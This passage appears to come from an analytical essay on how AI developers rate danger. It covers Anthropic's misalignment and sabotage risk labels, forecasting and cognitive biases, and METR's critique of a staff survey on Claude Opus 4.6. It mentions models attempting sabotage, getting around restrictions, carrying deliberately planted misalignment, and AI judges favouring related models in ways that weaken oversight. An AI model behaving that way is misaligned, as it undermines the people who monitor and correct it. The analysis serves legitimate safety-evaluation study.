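That figure counts people, so the share of individual ratings that changed may be much lower. It also isn't evidence of bias, since people may change their ratings in either direction. But many of these practitioners could not reproduce their own judgements, even using a documented procedure.

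One ambiguous question can be enough to change the label. If a flaw lets anyone on the internet take full control of a website, with no special conditions, it scores 9.8, or Critical. If the attacker needs an ordinary user account, the score drops to 8.8, or High. Now suppose anyone can open an account on the site for free. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the flaw may still label it differently. One may choose High because an account is needed, and the other Critical because a free account is no obstacle.

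Most participants knew about such problems and still considered the system useful. That is reasonable for sorting thousands of flaws, because one mislabelled flaw matters little. But a frontier developer rates only a few models a year. If one group of staff rates each model once, the company never learns how differently a second group, or the same group a few months later, would have rated it.

### Anthropic's label for misalignment risk

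Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk is the best AI example of a verbal label used repeatedly for the same kind of danger. In the first report, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models deployed that summer to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The summary inside the report, which Anthropic (2025) published with the announcement, has "not completely negligible" instead. Readers are unlikely to see a difference between the two phrases, but neither sets a limit that would let them check the rating.

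In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly the same words. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview added that the risk was higher than before, although the company thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far. The rating combines the chance that a model attempts something harmful with the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the risk rose because Mythos Preview was better at getting around restrictions and staff gave it more autonomy.

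| Report | Main model | Label | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Misaligned actions that contribute to later catastrophes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" | Catastrophes, including through innocent mistakes; eight named pathways |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | "Significantly harmful outcomes"; honest mistakes excluded; six pathways |
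| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" | Expected catastrophic harm; honest mistakes excluded; eight pathways |

The last column shows why the labels are hard to compare. In April, Anthropic dropped two pathways, sabotage inside other AI companies and inside governments, because Mythos Preview was not on general release. It also stopped counting honest mistakes. Both changes would lower the rated risk even if the model were no safer. Replacing "catastrophic" with "significantly harmful" could raise it by including smaller harms. Because of these changes, readers can't tell from the labels how much the danger grew between February and April.

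The label also varied between the April and August reports. Anthropic described the same assessment of Claude Fable 5 as "low" in June and "very low" in July.

None of these labels has a published range. In the method section of the April report, Anthropic explains which evidence it used for each half of the rating but gives no probability for "very low". Mowshowitz, who read all 186 pages of the August report, knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and would himself lean towards "medium". Yet in the February 2026 entry of its policy revision log, Anthropic (2023) describes its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk".

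Anthropic did quantify a related phrase. A footnote in the April report gives a proportional rise of at least 50 per cent in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of major harm. The example doesn't depend on the absolute level of risk, so a rise from 1 in a million to 1.5 in a million would qualify, as would a rise from 10 per cent to 15 per cent.

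METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". This agreement doesn't establish what probability the phrase stands for. The members of Kent's board also agreed on a phrase, but they meant different probabilities by it.

### What did the move to "low" mean?

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* presented the August change as a rise in the danger itself, reporting that Anthropic had raised its estimate because of recent cybersecurity incidents. But in the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had chosen "low" out of caution, because it had become less certain.

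A label such as "very low" could express at least three things. It could be the company's central estimate, meaning the level of risk it considers most likely. It could be an average over everything the company considers possible, including that its main argument is wrong. Or it could be a precautionary rating, deliberately set above the company's estimate to leave a safety margin.

A simple calculation shows how far the first two can differ. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 1 in 100 if they are not. With a 1 per cent chance that the arguments fail, the average risk is

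0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,100. If the incidents raise the chance of failure to 10 per cent, the average becomes

0.90 × 0.00001 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00101

or about 1 in 990. The most likely value is 1 in 100,000 both times, but the average has risen ninefold. Greater uncertainty has this effect whenever the possible error is mostly on one side, as it is when a risk is already thought to be tiny.

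In the August report, Anthropic defines the risk as expected harm, which is the second kind of quantity. Under that definition, greater uncertainty about the safety argument is a reason to raise the estimate itself, so calling the change caution understates it. But the published wording is also consistent with staff having worked out the most likely value and then moved up one level to be safe, in which case the underlying estimate may not have changed.

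The August report has another problem that a numerical scale would have exposed. One of its eight main claims is that the risk from engineered misalignment, which someone deliberately plants in a model, is "low". Mowshowitz points out that the overall risk must then be at least "low", since it includes this one. Anthropic could say that its arguments support "very low" overall only if "low" meant a smaller risk in the claim than in the final rating.

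The wording of the other claims is just as imprecise. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent the resulting catastrophe. If "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent and "very unlikely" means 10 per cent, the top of the IPCC's range, there is a 4 per cent chance that such misalignment exists and the precautions fail. If "very unlikely" instead means 1 in 1,000, the chance is 0.04 per cent. Two readers could therefore accept the whole argument and still estimate risks that differ by a factor of 100.

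The same report also moved the rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", for a different reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure that the filters had been off for eleven months, and reports that the company retroactively downgraded its verdict from February. Anthropic was correcting its view of the past in this case and allowing for doubt about the present in the other, but both ratings changed from "very low" to "low".

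### When is help "significant"?

Capability thresholds also contain vague words. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the weapons threshold that led to stronger safeguards was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Another threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states. OpenAI's High level in biology requires "meaningful" assistance to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021.

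In an imaginary trial, 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task without a model and 100 attempt it with one. Ten succeed in the first group and 15 in the second. One rater concludes that the model's help is significant because it increased successes by half, which would be a "very large" proportional increase by the standard of Anthropic's April footnote. Another concludes that the help isn't significant because the model made a difference to 5 people in 100 and 85 still failed.

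A statistician might agree with the second rater, but for a different reason. With groups of this size, the difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error (a measure of how much the result would vary by chance), so it is not statistically significant. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the difference would be about 3.4 standard errors and easily statistically significant, even though the model would be no more helpful. A rater who confuses the two meanings of "significant" would therefore be more likely to clear a model after a small trial.

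The raters could also disagree about what to measure. Suppose that making a weapon takes five independent steps, and a model raises a novice's chance of completing each one from 50 to 60 per cent. A rater who looks at each step separately sees a modest improvement. A rater who looks at the whole task sees the chance of success increase about two and a half times, from 3.1 to 7.8 per cent. Nobody in these examples has misread the data or relaxed a standard, so checking their work more carefully would not make them agree.

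Replacing a vague word with a number helps only if readers know what the number refers to. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described its threshold for AI research as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specifies the first meaning. Anthropic said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy, and it may always have intended that meaning, but the two meanings can lead to opposite ratings.

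The reason is that progress depends on computing power as well as on researchers. Suppose, as economists often do in simple models, that the rate of progress is proportional to

√(L × C)

where L is the effective amount of research work and C is the amount of computing power. If AI doubles L and C stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. A rater who is thinking of productivity says that the model has crossed the threshold, and a rater who is thinking of progress says that it hasn't. To double progress under this formula, AI would have to make researchers four times as productive. The square root is only an assumption, but the two readings coincide only if computing power doesn't limit progress at all.

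Vague wording by itself would scatter ratings rather than push them in one direction, because raters with no stake in the result would choose a mix of stricter and looser readings. Ratings become biased when the same people consistently prefer one reading. An outsider would find this hard to detect, because each rating would be defensible under the threshold's wording.

### The case for words

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets as opposed to the mathematicians, objected that his numerical ranges gave a false impression of precision. Their objection is stronger for AI catastrophes than it was for Yugoslavia. Intelligence analysts had past invasions to study, but there is no record of catastrophes caused by misaligned models from which to calculate a rate. On the risks of automated research, Anthropic's August report says that the probabilities are hard to assess and that staff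 "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A figure such as 0.3 per cent would hide that disagreement, and people would probably quote it without the accompanying explanation.

The February report on Opus 4.6 contains a number that adds little to a verbal rating. Anthropic wanted to support its researchers' belief that its training tasks are too narrow to encourage a model to seek power. The company admitted that it knew of no satisfactory definition of "narrow", so it asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score every training environment from 0, for no concern, to 100, for a highly concerning goal. No score was above 18, except in a small minority of environments where the grading failed. The exercise was useful as a search for outliers, since staff could have investigated any environment that scored 90. But a score of 18 out of 100 doesn't measure a probability or an amount of anything, so it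 is no easier to check than "low concern" would have been.

The poets are right that a numerical estimate needs a basis, but that doesn't justify leaving the words undefined, because defining a word requires no estimate. Anthropic could state that "very low" means a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" means one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, without claiming to know the risk precisely. Staff would still choose the label by judgement. If they couldn't decide between the two, they could give both and explain why. Readers in August would then have known whether the company's estimate had changed or only its confidence in it.

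Defining the labels numerically would expose the company to criticism, since a reader could then argue that 1 in 10,000 is too high a risk to accept. Staff who can't tell whether a risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 might also consider any numerical boundary dishonest, but they don't know enough to call the risk "very low" either.

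## What errors do human and AI judges make when they rate a model?

Even when "very low" is defined precisely, staff still have to judge whether the evidence meets the definition. Psychologists have measured how such judgements go wrong, mostly with quiz questions, puzzles and invented court cases, where they could check the answers or control what people saw. Applying their results to a developer's decision about a capability threshold means extrapolating. Some recent studies are closer to that decision, because researchers asked people what AI could do and then measured what it could do.

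### Overconfidence and anchoring

People are overconfident when they are surer of a judgement than their accuracy justifies. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked people for ranges they were 98 per cent sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. Out of 1,000 answers, about 20 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. A likely reason is that people start from a best guess and allow only for mistakes they can easily imagine.

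Specialists also make overconfident estimates. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976), in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, asked seven geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that was meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. The engineers judged the same embankment, so their errors were probably related. But like people who rate an AI model, they had to estimate how far a system was from a danger point that nobody had yet observed.

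Overconfidence pushes probability estimates towards both 0 and 100 per cent, but it can still bias decisions in one direction. In the earlier example, a developer should choose the higher category at any probability above 5 per cent. Overconfident staff might turn a 10 per cent chance into 2 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance into 98 per cent. The first change moves the model into the lower category, while the second doesn't affect its rating. With a cutoff this low, overconfidence can cause under-rating but not over-rating.

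Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen draws their later estimate toward it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll dice to determine how many months in prison the prosecutor would demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. Participants who rolled a 3 chose a sentence of about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 chose about eight, although they all knew the number came from the dice. One explanation is that a number brings to mind the facts that fit it. Another is that people adjust away from the number but stop too soon.

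For a new AI model, the natural anchor is the rating of the previous one. Suppose ability rises by 10 points with each release, and staff always place their estimate halfway between their last estimate and the correct value. Their estimates soon settle at 10 points too low, which is a full release behind. The halfway rule is invented, but staff would under-rate improving models under any rule of this kind. Staff have a better reason than the lawyers had to use the earlier number, because the previous model's ability is evidence about the new model's. The earlier rating causes bias only if staff give it too much weight.

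### Confirmation bias and conformity

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Wason (1960), in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. They had to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether these followed it too. Someone who suspected "numbers that go up by two" would typically propose 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fitted. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so 8, 10, 12 fitted both the guess and the real rule. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was wrong. Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement.

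A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and neglect the ways it could fail. She wanted engineers to try to show that it was unsafe. One of her examples was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

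One disaster isn't enough to show that safety cases do worse than other methods, and critics can at least challenge an argument that is written down. But Leveson's concern applies to Anthropic's risk reports, which support a conclusion with a series of claims. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report and judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially without fully automating it. Either confirmation bias or haste could explain this omission.

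Conformity, or adjusting one's answer to match a group's, makes errors harder to notice because everyone seems to agree. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Asch asked 123 men to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length. Each man sat with a group of actors who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The men gave the group's wrong answer in about 37 per cent of those trials, whereas people who judged the lines alone erred less than 1 per cent of the time. A dangerous capability is much harder to judge than the length of a line, so staff have more reason to defer to colleagues. Sometimes they would be right to, since a colleague may know something they don't.

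Conformity also removes most of the benefit of asking more people. If n people judge equally well and the correlation between their errors is r, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. With 16 people and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 16/8.5, or fewer than two.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

A trial at METR tested how well people judge how much AI speeds up technical work, which is close to what Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or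 barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers defined the effect of AI as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative result means that AI saved time. Beforehand, the programmers expected a result of −24 per cent. After the study, they believed it had been −20 per cent. The measured result was +19 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from +2 to +39. For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes with it, but they had needed 119.

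Even if the true effect was at the bottom of the interval, the programmers were still wrong by 22 percentage points. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 per cent and machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent, so pride in their own work can't fully explain the programmers' error. Experience with the tools did little to correct the first guess, partly because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without them.

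The sample was small, the projects were large and mature, and the tools are now old. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI slows down programmers in general. For ratings, the gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured matters more, because an AI developer that asks its staff how much a model helps them relies on the same kind of belief.

METR has had difficulty repeating the trial with newer tools. In the follow-up, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, AI changed completion time by an estimated −18 per cent (interval −38 to +9). For the 47 new recruits, the figure was −4 per cent (interval −15 to +9). Both intervals include zero. The estimates probably understate the time saved, because some programmers refused to work without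 AI and 30 to 50 per cent said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off.

METR thinks AI was probably saving programmers more time by early 2026, but calls its follow-up data very weak evidence of how much. The data therefore can't show whether programmers still overestimate the help they get. Programmers' belief that AI helps them also limited which people and tasks the researchers could study.

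### Twelve times faster, or twice?

A survey avoids this problem but relies on self-reports again. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For instance, a researcher may build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a week when the project barely needs it.

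Seven respondents put the gain in value at ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The survey has weaknesses, including a response rate of about 2 per cent among the people METR emailed.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suggests that its staff may have corrected for the known gap between belief and measurement, or may have given METR's earlier finding too much weight. The second would be a form of anchoring. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

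In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. After examining the company's data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that its overall acceleration was only about twofold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up employees does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

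Both numbers could be correct. If half the work of improving a model becomes 12 times faster and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before, the whole process takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so it is about 1.85 times as fast. Conformity may also have affected the polls. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, a workplace chat service, where people can usually see how colleagues have already voted.

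People who knew about these problems may still have been wrong in the other direction, by expecting too little acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. It also says that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They may not have been wrong, since METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

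### Experts who expected too little, and too much

Experts have more often guessed too low when forecasting how well models will do on tests. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, found that the best model solved none of these problems. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the institute asked a panel of AI experts to forecast the best score. The median forecast was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached the 33 per cent forecast for 2030, so the best score for 2026 will be at least that high.

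The size of the error is less certain than its direction. A reader commenting on the article pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast of 14 per cent corresponds to about two problems, so it was too low by about three. The same reader noted that earlier models had together solved three different problems, although none had solved more than one.

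Other forecasts also lean towards underestimating AI progress, though the results are mixed. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses 38 questions from a 2022 tournament, in which participants underestimated AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions, underestimated progress the most. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on tests of AI research and advanced mathematics. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills and is the closest of these tests to measuring a dangerous capability. Epoch AI thinks one reason is that some forecasters judged Cybench to be hard and did not extend the existing trend.

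Experts in biology have underestimated what models can do, and this can distort their estimates of risk. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected AI not to match a group of top virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 could already do so. The underlying study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, but at 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, including this one. Someone who wrongly thought these abilities were years away could therefore underestimate the present risk, even by their own reasoning.

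Forecasters made the opposite error, overestimating the effect of AI, when researchers tested people instead of models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to the steps for making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the results with predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to finish. In the trial, 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group did.

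The forecasts implied an uplift of 15 percentage points, but the trial found −1.4. With groups of this size, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −9 to +6 points, so a modest benefit is possible, but the forecast was almost certainly too high. Active Site ran the trial, and its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology* mentions signs that the models helped a little with individual tasks. The models date from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for current ones. Of the evidence here on human error, this trial comes closest to rating a dangerous capability, because the forecasters had to judge how much AI would help untrained people do hazardous laboratory work.

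| What people judged | Typical judgement | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| When AI would match top virologists at troubleshooting | After 2030 | Already true of o3 | Too low |
| Time programmers saved by using AI in early 2025 | 20% saved | 19% lost | Too high |
| Novices who would finish laboratory work with AI | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |

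In these four cases, people underestimated what models could do alone on a test and overestimated how much they would help a person. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and METR's surprise at Anthropic's acceleration doesn't fit the pattern. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a test presents a clear problem with an answer that graders can check, while a novice in a laboratory has to know what to ask, notice bad advice and carry out the steps by hand. Naam makes a similar argument about office work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, claiming that forecasts based on tests greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

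Staff may therefore err in different directions depending on what they have to guess. They will probably guess too low when they predict a model's score before testing it, but may guess too high when they already have a high score and estimate how much the model would help an amateur. Lowering every rating to correct for optimism, or raising every rating for safety, would make some ratings less accurate.

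### When a language model does the rating

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because a model can read far more transcripts than people can. Anthropic has used Claude to score its training environments for worrying goals and to review the company's August risk assessment. A model has no career at stake, but it may favour its own work or that of related models.

A model's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may simply be better. To account for this, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual knowledge and programming problems with checkable answers. Stronger models were mostly right when they preferred their own answers. But when their own answers were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer them anyway. Having models reason at length before judging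 reduced this preference for their own wrong answers.

Choosing a different model as the judge may not prevent bias. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) found that judges favoured models trained on text that the judge, or another model in its family, had written. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Adding more judges may therefore help little if they share the same blind spot, as with staff who conform to each other's views.

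These experiments used ordinary questions, so applying their results to danger ratings is an extrapolation. A judge that was too generous to a related model would over-rate its capability when scoring its plan for a biology experiment, but would under-rate the risk of misalignment when scoring its suspicious behaviour.

AI judges are commonly checked by how often they agree with human experts, but agreement tends to be lower on specialist subjects. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (2025), Szymanski and colleagues compared which of two answers model judges and human specialists preferred. They agreed 68 per cent of the time on dietetics and 64 per cent on mental health, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

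High agreement can also mislead when dangerous transcripts are rare. Suppose experts consider 20 of 1,000 transcripts dangerous. A judge that labelled every transcript safe would agree with the experts 98 per cent of the time and miss all 20.

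## How much could a staff survey show about Claude Opus 4.6?

Anthropic's rating of Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented case of a developer relying on its own employees' opinions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether the model could automate research in fields such as energy, cyberwarfare or AI. The company feared that very fast progress in one of these fields could shift power between countries, and that a model with dangerous goals could do far more harm if it was already doing the research. Staff used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields because they understood it best. They compared Opus 4.6 with an entry-level research scientist or engineer at Anthropic (grade L4), because a model that couldn't do that job would be a long way from replacing whole research teams.

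Anthropic could no longer use automated tests to determine whether Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set, Anthropic could have ruled out equivalence if the model had scored below 0.6, a threshold the test designer chose by judgement, but it scored 0.613. The company also tracked how quickly its models were improving, and believed with "low confidence" that the pace had been steady for about a year.

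Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, given better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a task). It deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance because earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. The respondents based their answers partly on experience with earlier versions of the model.

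According to the report, none of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Staff said it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to decide what to do first. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

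### How five people became none

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that, according to the model's system card, five of the 16 respondents initially chose something other than the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

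Four of them then put the chance below 50 per cent. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR summarised the results more accurately, saying that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

METR published two versions of its review in May 2026. The original covers the risk report as METR received it, while the updated version assumes Anthropic will correct the missing answer and one other detail. METR graded each problem by its effect on the risk report's main conclusion and rated none critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change that conclusion, a significant issue created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably change it.

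| METR's criticism | Grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "under 50%" | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no (original review only) | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The title and wording could have encouraged low answers | Minor |
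| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| The report left out the word "modest" before "scaffolding" (original review only) | Minor |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would become dangerous before other fields | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |

### Everything below 50 per cent

Suppose all 16 people thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an L4 within three months. Each would have chosen "under 50%", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. The result would have been the same if everyone had thought the chance was 49 per cent, or one in a million. This is range compression again, but here the questionnaire introduced it, before anyone assigned a rating.

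The difference would have mattered for safeguards, since a unanimous 30 per cent is six times the 5 per cent cutoff in the earlier example. Anthropic included the 50 per cent figure in its description of the question, so a careful reader could work out what a "no" meant, but not how close the staff had come to saying yes.

A larger sample would not have solved this problem. If Anthropic had asked 1,600 people and all of them had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the model could do the job, it would have reported 0 out of 1,600, which looks much more convincing. In a random sample, 0 out of 16 is compatible with up to about 17 per cent of all staff choosing a higher answer, using a 95 per cent confidence limit. With 0 out of 1,600, the limit falls to about 0.2 per cent. These limits apply only to the share of staff who would choose a higher answer. Staff could still put the model's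 chance of being able to do the job anywhere below 50 per cent.

METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write any percentage. With either change, surveying more people would make the average more precise. If people's estimates typically differed from the average by 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average would be 5 points with 16 independent answers and 2 points with 100.

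Even a precise average could be wrong if everyone made the same mistake. METR doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their work, because programmers in its own trial had believed that AI sped them up when it had slowed them down. It was especially sceptical that people could judge the limits of a model's abilities after using it only briefly. Staff had to make that judgement to answer the three-month question. An employee might know how Opus 4.6 had failed the day before but still have little idea what it could do with tools that nobody had built yet.

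### Checking only the high answers

METR considered the selective follow-up a minor issue. It worried that staff might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form, but saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. METR had seen only summaries of these conversations.

The grade seems too lenient, because following up on only one side's answers can bias a result even if nobody feels any pressure. Imagine that four of 16 people believe a model meets a threshold and 12 don't. One of the four misreads the question and gives a low answer, while three of the 12 misread it and give a high one, so there are six high answers. If the company talks to those six people and corrects every misunderstanding, three high answers remain. The true number is four, but the company hasn't found the person who gave a low answer by mistake. To do that, it would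 have to check the low answers too.

In this example, some follow-up was still better than none, since three is closer to four than six is. Anthropic had good reason to talk to people who seemed to have misunderstood the question. But if several of the five had misunderstood it, some of the other 11 may have too, and their mistakes could have gone in either direction.

The wording may also have lowered the answers. Anthropic called the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) was the tier of safeguards above the one that applied to Opus 4.6. In the introduction, Anthropic told staff that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4", which allows for either result. The label on the table containing the main question was more leading, because it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might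 anchor people to a low view of the model.

Nobody knows how much the wording mattered, because Anthropic didn't try another version. It could have given a neutral form to a randomly chosen half of the staff and compared the answers. With eight people in each group, the comparison would have revealed only a very large effect, so this is one problem a bigger sample would help with.

The missing word "modest" matters less, but it also made the result look stronger than it was. Staff had considered whether Opus 4.6 could replace an L4 with modest improvements to its scaffolding. Someone could answer no and still think a large engineering effort would succeed.

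### A conclusion METR accepted on other evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that if it had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, would have requested much more information, and might have called some of the problems critical.

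Evidence from outside the report persuaded METR. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months with no credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

The months of public use after the release are good evidence that the label was right, so the case is not an example of under-rating. But Anthropic didn't have that evidence in February, and it doesn't show that the survey would have detected a more capable model. Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view soon after the release in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). He thought that releasing the model with its existing level of safeguards was correct, but that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably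 for Opus 5.

METR's last two criticisms in the table would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had assumed that AI research would be automated early enough to give warning about other fields. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of models' performance with that of human experts in each field.

The other criticism is that staff were asked to rule out that the model could replace an L4, and they could do so with complete confidence even if it was already speeding up research dangerously. METR described a case in which AI writes all the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people decide what to study. Progress could become dramatically faster even though the model had not completely replaced anyone. The people in this arrangement would make up for most of the weaknesses that staff found in Opus 4.6, such as poor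 judgement about priorities.

### The next survey

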